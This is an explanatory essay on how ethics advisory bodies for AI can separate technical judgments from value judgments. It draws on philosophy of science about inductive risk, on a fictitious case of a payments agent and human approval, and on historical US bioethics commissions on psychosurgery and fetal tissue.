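# How ethics advisory bodies for AI should divide technical and value judgments

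## What do ethics advisory bodies do, and what is a recommendation made of?

An ethics advisory body is a group that advises a government, company or other organisation on what to do about a morally contested matter, but has no power to decide the matter itself. Some bodies are permanent, while others disband after writing one report. Their subjects have included experiments on prisoners, human cloning, the definition of death and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Members usually come from several fields, such as medicine, law, the sciences, philosophy and theology, and they give their advice in a written opinion or report. Nobody has to follow that advice, and Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, called persuasion the only true power a commission has.

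Ethics advisory bodies are easy to confuse with other institutions that deal with the same technologies. A technical panel answers only questions about what the evidence shows or what is likely to happen, such as how often a drug damages the liver. A regulator makes or enforces binding rules. A research ethics committee also makes binding decisions, but only about individual studies. Under the Department of Health and Human Services' *IRB review of research* (2020), a US research ethics committee, called an "institutional review board" (IRB), can approve a study, require changes to it or refuse it. Its members should not weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the study's findings, such as effects on public policy. A government that sets up an ethics advisory body often wants advice on those effects.

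A body's mandate is the set of questions that its sponsor asks or permits it to answer. *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees* (Köhler, Reis and Saxena, 2020) reports that governments in many poorer countries have extended the mandate of an existing research ethics committee to include general advice.

### From research scandals to AI boards

In 1972, a whistleblower revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years observing untreated syphilis in poor African American men in rural Alabama. Congress responded in 1974 by creating the country's first national ethics advisory body, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. According to *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook‐Deegan, 2017), the heart surgeon Christiaan Barnard and the biochemist Arthur Kornberg had warned Congress that moralisers would use such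 a commission to obstruct science. Others, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, argued that many decisions about new biological technologies were not just technical and needed public deliberation.

The U.S. Congress's mandate for the commission mixed questions of fact and value, often within one paragraph. The commission had to study how American doctors had used psychosurgery (brain surgery to change behaviour or emotions) over a five-year period and then "determine the appropriateness of its use". It had to find out how much research involved living fetuses, and for what purposes, and to recommend within four months under what circumstances, if any, such research should go ahead. A further study was to cover "projected" advances in biomedicine, so the job included forecasting from the start. Exactly five of the eleven members had to have experience of research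 on human subjects. The commission could not make rules, but the Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare had to publish each recommendation within 60 days and decide on it within another 180, giving public reasons for any refusal.

Capron lists seven federal bodies between 1974 and 2016. Brian and Cook‐Deegan count nine because they include two panels attached to the health department. The bodies' results varied widely. The President's Commission, which succeeded the National Commission, published a report on the definition of death in 1981, and by Brian and Cook‐Deegan's account every state adopted a statute modelled on it. The Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee of 1988 to 1990 published nothing. In 1994 President Clinton rejected an embryo research panel's most controversial recommendation within hours of its report but adopted many of the others. Brian and Cook‐Deegan think the panel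 still helped Clinton by letting him take a position to its right. Politicians have also used such bodies to let a heated dispute cool.

France set up a permanent national committee in 1983, and international organisations soon followed. University of Birmingham's *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems (Part 1)* dates a Council of Europe expert committee to 1985 and a European Union group on biotechnology to 1991. In 1997 the European Commission replaced that group with one whose mandate covered all of science and technology. In 2005 UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, urged every member state to establish ethics committees. *Taking stock of the availability and functions of National Ethics Committees worldwide* (Hummel, Adam and colleagues, 2021) counts 124 national committees in 100 countries as of November 2019. Only 50 were general bioethics committees, while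 41 mainly reviewed research projects. The count includes committees that had since stopped work if they were active in 2010 or later.

Bodies for AI came next, in governments and in companies. The World Health Organization formed an expert group on AI for health in 2019. That same year, Google announced an outside council of eight members, which was to meet four times. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) now opens with a note, dated April 4, that ends the council. Some employees had campaigned against one of its members. New bodies keep appearing. Canadian Heritage's *Ministers Miller and Solomon announce members of the Advisory Council* (2026) introduced a council on AI and culture on November 19.

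The survey by Köhler and colleagues gives the broadest picture of how the national committees work. They wrote to 146 committees in early 2018 and got answers from 87, in 84 countries. The median committee had 15 members. Nearly all had someone from medicine, and 82.7% had a philosopher or bioethicist. What the philosopher or bioethicist contributes is disputed. In 1988 the philosopher Mary Warnock wrote of national committee members that "there is no such thing as an ethical expert" (quoted in Pykett, Antanavičiūte and colleagues, *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems*, 2026).

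Only 40.2% of the committees reported no worries about their independence, perhaps because 61 of the 87 had government-appointed members. The median committee issued only two opinions, reports or recommendations a year, and almost a quarter made no ethics recommendation to their government in 2017. About half decided by consensus alone, 9 by voting alone, and 31 by some mixture of the two. The committees reported these figures themselves, and two fifths of those contacted did not take part.

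Of the 87, 77 received expert technical advice. The survey does not show how they used it, or whether the experts supplied only facts or also, in effect, told the committee what to recommend.

### A recommendation taken apart

Suppose that a company sells small businesses an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own, and that the agent pays their bills. At present an employee of the company approves each payment. The company asks its ethics board whether it can drop this step, and the board advises against: the agent should not make payments without human approval. (The company and all the numbers below are fictitious.)

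This advice rests partly on a claim about how often the agent will err. Suppose it makes 100,000 payments a month, 20 of them go wrong with the approval step in place, and the engineers expect 50 to go wrong without it. Dropping the step would then cause 30 extra wrong payments a month. This is a technical judgment, meaning a judgment about what is, was or will be the case. When a recommendation rests on a technical judgment, that judgment is its technical premise. Here the premise is also a forecast, because the engineers tested the agent last month but the advice concerns next year, when the underlying model may have changed and fraudsters will have had time to study its weaknesses.

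If a wrong payment costs $400 on average, the 30 extra errors cost $12,000 a month. If the company saves $40,000 a month by no longer paying approvers, the change looks worthwhile on a plain sum of gains and losses. To support its advice, the board must add a value judgment, which is a judgment about what is good, acceptable, fair or owed. This is the value premise of the advice. It could be, for instance, that the company should not impose more than 10 extra wrong payments a month on its customers for the sake of savings that it keeps. Much of this judgment concerns who gains and who loses. If the company refunded every loss in full and passed the savings on to customers, a board with the same principles might well accept all 30 errors.

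Let *d* be the expected number of extra wrong payments and *t* the largest number that the board finds acceptable. The board should advise against the change if *d* is greater than *t*. Here *d* is 30 and *t* is 10, so it should advise against the change. If a better model brought the errors without approval down to 25 a month, *d* would be 5, and the same value premise would support the opposite advice. A board that accepted the engineers' figure of 30 but set *t* at 40 would also give the opposite advice.

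Members can also agree on the advice while disagreeing about how many extra errors to expect and how many are acceptable. Two members might both want to keep the approval step, one because she expects 5 extra errors and finds even one unacceptable, the other because he would tolerate 20 but expects 30. If a good trial later shows that *d* is 5, the second member should change his position, but the first has no reason to. Someone who had read only the board's conclusion couldn't tell whether the trial result should affect it.

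Real cases are more complicated than this. A single fault could misdirect thousands of payments in an hour, and a monthly average would then be a poor guide to the risk. Defining a "wrong" payment may also not be a purely technical task, and philosophers dispute how far technical premises can be separated from value premises. But even a rough separation can show how an advisory body's work can go wrong.

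### How the division fails

Technical experts can settle the value question without anyone noticing. For example, engineers might tell the board only that the agent is "reliable enough for payments" because fewer than 1 in 1,000 go wrong, without sending the error counts. An engineer may have copied that cut-off from an older product where the company, not the customer, bore the losses. If the board then spends its meeting on the wording of the customer notice, the engineers will have decided what error rate is acceptable, though nobody asked them for a value judgment.

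Early Covid-19 policy may have presented a value judgment as science. Pykett and colleagues interviewed 60 ethics advisers and civil servants in Australia, Germany and the UK. One Australian adviser told them that early policy had really been "following the science plus a value claim", which was that the country would avoid deaths even if that damaged the economy. The adviser thought people should have acknowledged this as an ethical claim at the time, and that failing to do so contributed to the later backlash against long lockdowns in Western Australia. This is one person's reading with hindsight, and the backlash might have come anyway. Still, the logical point seems right, because an infection curve doesn't imply a lockdown without a judgment about how much a prevented death should count against lost work and schooling.

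Ethicists can make the reverse mistake and assume a disputed fact. The payments board might reason carefully about accountability and consent while taking for granted that human approvers catch the agent's errors. An approver who sees 400 requests a day may approve nearly all of them without checking. If 48 payments a month go wrong with approval and 50 without it, then *d* is 2, and the board's own value premise no longer supports its advice. Better moral reasoning would not have exposed the problem, because finding it required measuring what approvers do. The survey found that most national committees consult technical experts, but this only helps if members realise which of their assumptions to ask about.

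Each group may also leave a question to the other. The engineers report that *d* is 30 and say the board should decide whether that is acceptable. The board recommends that the company allow unapproved payments once the agent is "sufficiently reliable", and trusts the engineers to know when that is. Both groups have rightly kept to their own expertise, but neither has chosen *t*, so in practice a product manager with a launch date to meet will probably choose it.

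Some advisers deliberately avoid giving a verdict. One adviser told Pykett and colleagues that advisers often do not give "a green flag or a red flag" but show where more nuance is needed. Another described setting out the values at stake and leaving the decision to those with democratic authority. This is a reasonable way to advise an elected government, provided the government understands that it still has to make the choice. It is harder to defend inside a company, where the customers who would bear the losses did not elect the person who decides.

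## Can technical and value judgments be kept apart?

In the payments example, the engineers reported an error rate and the board decided what rate was acceptable. Philosophers discuss this division of labour as the value-free ideal, which holds that scientists should not rely on moral or political values when they judge whether the evidence supports a finding. Values may still guide other decisions about research. A government can fund cancer research because it cares about cancer, and an ethics committee can forbid a cruel experiment.

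### The case for separation

One argument for the value-free ideal appeals to democracy. Political decisions depend on scientific findings, so experts who let their own moral views shape those findings would help set society's goals though no one elected them. Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, adds that individuals would also lose some control over their own lives, because they rely on the same findings in private decisions.

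Defenders also appeal to trust. A factory owner and a family living downstream want different rules for the same chemical, and both will accept a toxicologist's estimate only if they think it didn't depend on who asked for it. After the Reagan administration took office in 1981, new staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) revised an assessment of formaldehyde, removing its highest risk estimates and playing down the studies in which rats had developed cancer. People who have seen an estimate change with the government have less reason to believe the next one, even if it is honest.

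In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council turned the ideal into administrative advice in its report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, which distinguished risk assessment from risk management. Assessors identify a hazard, estimate how its effects grow with the dose and how many people receive each dose, and combine the results into a description of the risk. Managers weigh that risk against costs, engineering limits and public concerns, and choose a rule.

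The committee wanted agencies to keep this distinction clear but did not want to move assessment into a separate institution. It also accepted that assessors must sometimes choose between assumptions when the evidence favours neither, for instance when they extrapolate from rats on high doses to people on low ones. It proposed that agencies publish guidelines for such choices in advance. The committee therefore did not think risk assessment was purely factual, although people often cite its report in favour of strict separation.

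### Why accepting a finding takes a value judgment

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, gave the best-known argument against the ideal. He thought it too easy to point out that values influence which problems scientists study, since a defender can reply that this choice comes before the science starts. His own argument concerns the science itself:

1. Part of a scientist's job is to accept or reject hypotheses.
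2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. How bad a mistake would be is a moral question, so scientists make value judgments as part of their work.

People rightly want very strong evidence that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they need less to accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound. How much evidence is enough depends on the harm a mistake would do, and this applies to statistical conventions too. Many researchers accept a result if their test would produce a false alarm at most 5% of the time, but nothing in statistics makes 5% the right figure. Philosophers use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one, where each error harms someone.

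A simple case shows how much can turn on it. Suppose the engineers estimate a 5% chance that, without human approval, a single fault will misdirect thousands of payments in the coming year. Suppose also that human approvers would catch the fault. The board can then make two mistakes. If it keeps the approval step and no fault would have occurred, the company has paid the approvers for nothing. Call this cost *B*. If the board drops the step and the fault occurs, the losses exceed the saved pay by some amount. Call this *H*. With *p* for the chance of the fault, the expected costs of error are:

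keeping approval: (1 − *p*) × *B*

dropping approval: *p* × *H*

The board should keep approval when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*B*. Adding *pB* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, and therefore:

*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

One board member counts only the refunds the company would owe, and puts *H* at 9 when *B* is 1. Her threshold is 1/10, or 10%. Since 5% is below it, she would allow unapproved payments. Another also counts the small businesses that would close because their workers and suppliers went unpaid, and he puts *H* at 99. His threshold is 1/100, or 1%, so he would keep the restriction. They agree on the 5%, and neither has made a technical error. At 5%, the advice changes when *H* reaches 19 times *B*.

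An engineer who used the first member's threshold could in good faith have told the board that the agent was "not at risk of a major fault", but one who used the second member's could not.

The formula covers only two options, requiring approval for all payments or for none, although the company could keep approval for large payments only. It also leaves out who bears each cost. Using it means assuming that the board should minimise expected cost. Jeffrey (1956) used that rule in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* but also discussed the minimax rule, which is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under minimax, the board should keep approval whenever *H* is greater than *B*, however unlikely the fault, and the two members would agree. Jeffrey thought minimax far too pessimistic for general use but allowed that some decisions call for maximum caution, and identifying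 those decisions requires another value judgment.

### Choices that never reach the decision-maker

Rudner wrote about the risk a scientist takes in accepting a hypothesis. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, argued that scientists take the same kind of risk much earlier, when they choose methods and record data. Her main example is a study, published in 1978, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats with dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Regulators relied on the study long afterwards.

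Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers from a dioxin study in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours each time. The paper industry requested the third reading, in which seven pathologists disagreed and settled the doubtful cases by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin rules. Calling every doubtful growth harmless will miss some cancers and may expose the public to too much dioxin, while calling every one a cancer may burden industry with needless rules. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help prevent bias, but here they could recognise the high-dose slides from other liver damage.

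The scientists then had to interpret the counts. Rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than undosed rats. This could mean that dioxin is harmless below some dose, or that the study was too small to detect the harm. Each group had only 50 female rats, so a one-percentage-point rise in cancer would average half an extra case per group, which no test could detect. The same rise among a million people would mean 10,000 extra cancers. According to Douglas, countries that assumed a harmless dose exists permitted about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not, such as the United States.

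Some philosophers replied to Rudner that the people who use a finding should worry about the consequences of error. Douglas answers that users cannot weigh a choice they never hear about. A regulator who receives a tumour count cannot reconsider each doubtful slide. She also thinks scientists have the same duty as anyone else to consider the foreseeable harm their mistakes might cause.

Douglas argues that values may affect how much evidence scientists demand, but that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it. She also accepts that values matter little where the chance of error is tiny or where an error would affect nobody outside the field. Her argument seems strongest against experts who report a single conclusion without disclosing the choices behind it. It has less force against a panel that reports all three readings of the slides and what follows from each.

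### Reporting the odds instead

Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. Suppose a batch of polio vaccine may contain live virus, and a doctor wants to give it to children while a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. If the chance of live virus is 5%, the vet, who will accept a risk of up to 10%, should use the batch, and the doctor, who will accept only 1%, should throw it away. A scientist who declares the vaccine "free of live virus" or "not free" will mislead one of them. Applying the stricter standard to everyone does not help, because the vet would then waste good vaccine. The scientist should report the 5% and let each of them decide.

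This works well for the two board members, who can both use the engineers' figure. But Rudner had foreseen the reply. He wrote that a scientist who reports that the probability is 5% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5%, and has again decided that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept claims about probabilities any more than other claims. Still, he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view, and he did not explain how a scientist could report a probability without in some sense accepting it.

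Rudner seems right that a value judgment can come in here, but how much it matters depends on the case. If the engineers' evidence supports any figure from 4% to 6%, both board members can keep their advice, since neither threshold lies in that range. If it supports anything from 0.5% to 15%, the range includes both thresholds, and a report of "5%" would hide the uncertainty that each member most needs to know about. The engineers need a rough idea of the thresholds to judge whether their uncertainty matters, so the board may need to talk to them before they finish their work. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* reaches a compatible conclusion, defending Jeffrey's ideal for cases where methods add little uncertainty about the estimate and people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the report.

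Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), revives Rudner's conclusion by examining how advisers have to report their findings. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its authors use a fixed scale on which "likely" means a probability of 66% to 100% and "about as likely as not" means 33% to 66%. If their evidence supports a range of 60% to 75%, neither phrase fits. They can pick one anyway, or report the range in figures and risk that busy officials will skip it. Either way, they must consider which misunderstanding would do more harm.

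Coarse scales do have the advantage of being less sensitive to modelling choices. The philosopher Eric Winsberg has argued that climate scientists cannot remove the influence of values from their probabilities, which depend on choices that modellers made over decades and that nobody can now trace. Parker, in *Values and Uncertainties in Climate Prediction, Revisited*, replies that many of those choices had practical causes, such as a team already having computer code for one process and not for another. She adds that small changes in a model will alter a precise probability but will rarely move a result from "likely" to "very likely".

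In its 2007 report, the IPCC judged it "likely" that warming would fall between 40% below and 60% above the average of the models' projections. That range was often wider than individual studies' 90% probability ranges, because the IPCC allowed for weaknesses in the studies. Parker concludes that coarser estimates reduce the influence of values, but she does not think they answer Rudner, since someone must still decide that the coarse estimate is good enough.

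### Hedging until nothing is in doubt

Betz tries to stop this regress. He agrees that scientists need value judgments if they must assert unhedged claims such as "dioxin causes cancer at current exposures". But advisers can instead say that something is possible, that the evidence has not ruled it out, or that it follows from a certain assumption. Betz argues that a claim weakened far enough becomes as certain as "coal burns", so nobody needs to worry about its inductive risk. He cites the IPCC's guidance to its authors, which distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a poorly understood process up to a full probability distribution, and specifies the kind of statement permitted in each.

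In the dioxin case, the scientists could have carried every reading of the slides and every plausible dose model through their calculations and reported all the results. That would answer much of Douglas's complaint, because the regulator would see how the permitted level depends on each choice. But three readings, two dose models and three significance levels already give 18 results, and somebody has to decide which ones go on the first page.

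Critics of Betz also doubt that many useful statements about new technologies could be as certain as "coal burns". An AI panel could say with complete confidence that a serious accident next year is possible, but a board could not do much with that. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue that scientists face an unavoidable trade-off between saying more and hedging more. A bold claim may be false and a heavily hedged one may leave people without a warning they needed, so the right balance depends partly on how bad each failure would be.

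Most philosophers of science who work on this question now reject the strict ideal. Stamenkovic (2024) calls the shift a "value-laden turn", although Brown notes that the consensus is incomplete. The arguments don't seem to justify abandoning separation altogether. Rudner and Douglas show that experts cannot remove every value judgment from their work, but Jeffrey and Betz show that they can remove many, often with little difficulty, by giving probabilities, ranges and assumptions instead of verdicts. In the payments case, whether the threshold is 1% or 10% matters far more than any value judgment hidden in an estimate of 4% to 6%. The hidden judgments can decide the outcome when the estimate runs from 0.5% to 15%.

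### Words that describe and evaluate at once

Mixed terms, such as "safe" or "catastrophic", both describe and evaluate, which creates a problem that better reporting of probabilities does not solve. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova examined scientific claims that contain such terms in *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018). Researchers can test the causal claim that long commutes reduce well-being, but to do so they must measure well-being, and any measure presupposes a view of what makes a life go well. One researcher may ask people how happy they feel, while another may ask whether they are achieving their aims. The two could agree on every observation and still disagree about whether long commutes reduce well-being.

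This differs from inductive risk because it would remain even if the evidence were perfect. An engineer who says "there is a 5% chance that the agent is unsafe" has followed Jeffrey's advice but has not said what counts as unsafe. Betz acknowledges that his defence does not address this kind of criticism.

"Safe" has at least two meanings in Douglas's dioxin case. If a chemical does no harm below a certain dose, doses below it are safe in the sense that they have no effect. Scientists generally assume that no such dose exists for chemicals that damage DNA, and US regulators have accepted a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. In a country of 300 million people, that would mean 300 extra cancers. Someone who calls this level "safe" has judged 300 cancers acceptable, but most listeners will probably think the chemical harms nobody.

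The term "catastrophic" also combines technical and value judgments. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) counts an AI risk as catastrophic if, among other conditions, a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Engineers can try to estimate the chance of such an incident. But setting the threshold at 50 is a value judgment, and so is counting each incident separately, which leaves out a fault that kills one person in each of a thousand accidents.

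Alexandrova wants scientists to keep mixed terms, because people care about well-being and not just questionnaire scores. She wants researchers to state the values in their definitions, check whether anyone disputes those values and, if so, consult the people the research concerns. An advisory body can do something similar by fixing the definition before the experts start work. Once the payments board has defined "unsafe" as more than 10 extra wrong payments a month, the engineers can estimate whether the agent is unsafe without adding their own value judgment. The body should then repeat the definition whenever it uses the word, because readers will otherwise assume a different one.

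### Four ways of dividing the work

If experts can remove most but not all value judgments from their reports, an ethics advisory body has to decide how closely to work with them. Most of the discussion is about four models, and the payments engineers would have a different job under each.

Under strict separation, the engineers estimate *p*, describe how uncertain it is and make no recommendation. The board chooses the threshold. Everyone can see who is responsible for what, and the board can replace a value premise without repeating the technical work. The main weakness, which Douglas identified, is that choices made early in the research may settle the matter before the board sees it. *Technocratic legitimacy and the value-free ideal* (2023) adds a political objection. Experts can nearly always make a reasonable case for a different method or for more data, so a company that dislikes a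 rule can usually find a qualified expert to dispute the science behind it. People then fight over values by arguing about methods, and the more a regulator insists that the science alone must justify its decision, the easier that decision is to block.

The National Research Council itself proposed a closer partnership in *Understanding Risk* (1996). In this model, officials, scientists and the people affected work together from the start, including on defining the problem. They alternate between analysis and deliberation, using each to guide the other. The small businesses that use the payments agent might say that they could absorb an average loss but not a late payroll, and the engineers would then estimate the chance of a late payroll instead of the average loss. Experts must explain their methods to lay people and let them influence the questions, though not the answers. That limit is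 hard to enforce. Participants may bargain over an estimate, and a later reader may be unable to tell the scientists' findings from what the group agreed on. The process is also slow, and its results depend on who has the means to attend.

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. contrasts the expert who acts as an honest broker, setting out a range of options and leaving the choice to others, with the issue advocate, who argues for one option. An honest broker would tell the payments board that it could keep approval for every payment, keep it only above $1,000, drop it and refund all losses, or run a three-month trial, and would explain the likely results of each. Pielke thinks a committee with varied views can do this better than one person. This model corrects the all-or-nothing choice in the threshold formula. However, no list of options is complete, and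 a broker who leaves out the refund scheme may have decided the question without meaning to. The model is also a poor fit when the sponsor has asked for a recommendation.

The economist Ottmar Edenhofer and the philosopher Martin Kowarsch go further in *Cartography of pathways* (2015), which draws on work for the IPCC, whose mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. They compare experts to mapmakers. Each path on the map includes a goal, the means of reaching it and the side effects, and people may revise the goal once they see the consequences of the means. A government might favour a strict limit on warming until it learns that one way of meeting it would convert large areas of farmland to energy crops and raise food prices. Experts therefore have to discuss values openly, but they present rival goals without choosing between them.

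*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier, 2021) recommends a similar method. Advisers would state social values as separate premises, without endorsing them, and work out several policy packages to serve different goals.

When people disagree about goals as well as facts, this model probably helps a decision-maker more than the others do, because it shows how the advice changes with each premise. It also takes the most work. The mapmakers must still choose which paths to draw, outsiders may find the underlying models impossible to check, and forecasts of distant side effects can be little better than guesses. The IPCC can draw on hundreds of authors over several years, but a company board with eight members and a month to advise could work out two or three paths at most, and would have to pick them before knowing which ones mattered.

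## What did bioethics commissions do when the facts were disputed?

Experts can report probabilities and ranges only if somebody has studied the question. American bioethics commissions have often had to give advice without such studies, or with studies that their members interpreted differently. Three of these disputes left a detailed public record: one in 1977 over brain surgery for mental illness, one in 1988 over transplants of fetal tissue, and one between 2002 and 2004 over stem cells and ageing. Only the commission on brain surgery collected new data.

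### Psychosurgery

American surgeons performed an estimated 40,000 lobotomies, most of them in the decade after 1945. The number fell sharply in the late 1950s, as psychiatric drugs became available and reports of side effects spread. In the 1960s surgeons began to destroy much smaller areas of the brain, and critics warned of a revival. They feared medical harm and also political abuse, because three doctors had suggested in 1967 that surgery might help prevent urban riots.

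In 1973 a senator proposed a two-year ban on psychosurgery in federally funded facilities while the new National Commission studied it. Congress kept the study but dropped the ban, saying it knew too little to justify one. Surgeons could therefore continue operating while the commission worked.

The commission's report appeared in the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Use of Psychosurgery in Practice and Research* (1977). In June 1975 a group of consultants, mostly doctors and psychologists, met one commissioner and the staff to plan the inquiry. They recommended surveying published research and having former patients examined by specialists who had taken no part in the operations. They admitted that the examination would have a serious weakness because nobody independent had tested most of these patients before surgery, which would make it hard to tell what the surgery had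 changed.

The psychologist Elliot Valenstein, who carried out the survey, found 152 articles that gave results for patients, and more than half of them mentioned no objective test. On a scale of scientific quality from 1 (best) to 6, almost 90% of the American articles scored 4 or worse. American surgeons were doing about 400 operations a year, and four surgeons performed 48% of those reported in 1973. Some of the most active surgeons told Valenstein that, of their 600 patients, one was black, two were Asian American and six were Hispanic. These figures came from the surgeons themselves, but they counted against the charge that surgeons were singling out minorities.

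Two teams then examined 61 patients. Hans-Lukas Teuber and Suzanne Corkin at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were already studying cingulotomy, which destroys a small part of a brain region involved in emotion, and the commission paid them to speed up and enlarge their study. Allan Mirsky and Maressa Orzack at Boston University examined people who had undergone several different operations.

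| | MIT | Boston University |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 34, all from one surgeon | 27, from other surgeons |
| Comparison | 18 took tests before and after surgery; healthy people took some of the same tests | 8 patients without surgery, of similar age, sex and illness |
| Time since surgery | 4 to 18 months | 2 to 9 years |
| Benefits | Complete or nearly complete relief for 9 of 11 pain patients; full or partial relief for 5 of 7 with depression; mixed results for the other 16 | Very favourable results for 14; moderate improvement for 7 |
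| Losses on tests | Learning a maze by touch, though this generally improved with time | Switching between categories when sorting cards |

The commissioners concluded that more than half of the patients had improved significantly and that there was "at least tentative evidence" that some forms of psychosurgery could help. They added that the surgery had not caused significant neurological or psychological impairment in any patient. This summary was generous, because three patients with no history of seizures had them after their operations, and one still needed medication for them. The commissioners may have had good reasons for not counting these cases, but they did not mention them when they explained their advice. Even if no patient had been harmed, that would have proved little about the surgery's safety. If an operation seriously harms 3% of patients, there is still about a 16% chance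 (0.97 to the power of 61) of finding no such case in a random group of 61.

The advice was more cautious than the summary, but the commissioners did not recommend a ban. Until researchers had demonstrated that an operation was safe and effective, a hospital's review board would have to approve each case. It would check the surgeon's competence, the patient's suitability and consent, and the plans for testing the patient before and after surgery. For patients living in mental institutions, a national board would first have to find that the operation had "demonstrable benefit" for their disorder, based if possible on results in patients living outside institutions. Prisoners, children and people committed against their will would also need a court's approval. Surgeons would report every operation to a national register to help supply the evidence the commission lacked.

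Patricia King, a law professor, dissented from two of the eight recommendations. She wanted a court to review the case of every patient in an institution, including those who had committed themselves. The other commissioners had assumed that these patients were freer to refuse than patients committed by a court. King pointed out that they had no data on this, and that some of these patients might have "agreed" to enter a hospital in exchange for reduced criminal charges. The commission's safeguards depended on how people came to be in mental hospitals, but it had spent nearly two years investigating what surgery did to patients without looking into this.

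In *The Attempted Revival of Psychosurgery*, the health lawyer Annas criticized the data. He argued that 61 patients were too few and that they all came from four surgeons who had volunteered their cases, when surgeons are unlikely to volunteer their failures. The commission had also widened Congress's definition of psychosurgery to include operations that relieve the emotional response to pain, which were less controversial and worked better. Leaving out the pain patients would lower the success rate from more than half to about 43%. Almost half of the remaining patients had undergone more than one operation, and if their earlier operations counted as failures, the rate would fall below 30%. Annas noted that this was lower than one published estimate of the placebo effect of surgery.

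He did not insist that his own reading was correct. He wrote that the important question was who decides what is "safe and effective", and he wanted a statistician or epidemiologist on the proposed national board. He seems right that the studies could not support a general success rate, but the commission's advice did not depend on one. If surgery had helped 43% of patients whom nothing else had helped, it would still make sense to allow the operations under review. The advice is much harder to defend if surgery worked no better than a placebo, since surgeons would then be destroying brain tissue for no added benefit. Neither study could rule this out because neither included patients who had only a sham operation. Teuber himself had warned that the surgeons' devotion to their patients might explain much of the benefit.

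The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare replied in November 1978, almost a year after its legal deadline, with its *Determination of the Secretary Regarding the Recommendation on Psychosurgery* (1978). The reply kept little of the commission's caution. Officials wrote that psychosurgery "has positive results and rarely has negative side effects", so new legislation was unnecessary. They proposed that professional societies form a committee to regulate the operations voluntarily. Within the department's own health programmes, they went further than the commission and planned to ban the operations on prisoners, children, people committed against their will and anyone unable to consent. The commissioners had thought it unfair to deny such people a treatment that might help them. Officials accepted the commission's facts but gave more weight to public concern, and the ban would change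 little because few if any of these operations took place in federal programmes.

The inquiry's influence was modest. In *Bioethics Commissions*, Gray (1995) surveyed former commissioners and staff, 12 of whom replied. Seven named the psychosurgery report among those that had gone unused, and four named it among those that had had a critical effect on policy. Some thought doctors had ignored it because medical practice lay outside the commission's expertise. This is weak evidence, because it relies on 12 people's memories after 16 years and Gray had worked for the commission. But it does suggest that collecting data was not enough to make the advice authoritative.

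### Fetal tissue

Fetal cells grow quickly and provoke a weaker immune reaction than mature tissue, so researchers in the 1980s hoped to transplant them into people with Parkinson's disease or diabetes. In October 1987 the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, asked the health department to approve an experiment with tissue from an abortion. In March 1988 Robert Windom, the assistant secretary for health, suspended federal funding for all such transplants and told NIH to seek outside advice.

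Childress, in *Deliberations of the Human Fetal Tissue Transplantation Research Panel*, describes what happened next from the inside, as one of the panel's 21 members. Windom set ten questions:

1. Is it morally relevant that the tissue comes from an induced abortion?
2. Would using the tissue encourage women to have abortions, and could anything reduce this effect?
3. Does asking a woman for her consent amount to an illegal inducement to abort?
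4. Is her consent enough?
5. Should there be a ban on donating to relatives and friends, and would it make transplants less likely to succeed?
6. How would transplants affect abortion clinics, including the timing and method of abortions?
7. How does the tissue reach the researcher, and who pays for what?
8. Do state restrictions on research with dead fetuses apply to transplants?
9. Have there been enough animal studies to justify transplants in humans?
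10. Could cultured cells replace fresh tissue, and how soon?

Technical, legal and value questions appear side by side, and several require forecasts. The panel had little chance to gather evidence for its answers. It had few staff, and NIH had expected it to finish in one meeting. It ended up holding three between September and December 1988 and heard more than 50 invited speakers.

The main dispute was whether successful transplants would lead to more abortions. The majority thought this highly unlikely. Women had been able to donate fetal tissue to research for 30 years, and nobody had found that this raised the number of abortions. This was weak evidence, because the earlier research had rarely involved transplants, and a woman who is unsure about an abortion might care much more about treating someone with Parkinson's disease than about supplying a laboratory. The critics thought this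 hope would persuade some women, but they had no strong evidence either. Childress writes that the debate came down to speculation and to the moral question of "which way society should err in such a situation of doubt". This is the problem of inductive risk in a case where neither side could estimate the probability.

The majority tried to make the forecast matter less. Under its guidelines, clinic staff could not mention donation until a woman had decided to have an abortion, unless she asked. She could not choose or know who received the tissue, a rule prompted by a few women who had proposed becoming pregnant to help a sick relative. Nobody could pay her to donate, and clinics could recover only their expenses. Researchers could not influence when or how the abortion took place. The panel also asked the government to review the rules regularly.

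The panel acknowledged a gap in these safeguards. Fetal tissue deteriorates quickly, so staff would have to ask for it before the abortion, when a woman could still change her mind. The guidelines could separate her decisions about abortion and donation but could not ensure that one never affected the other.

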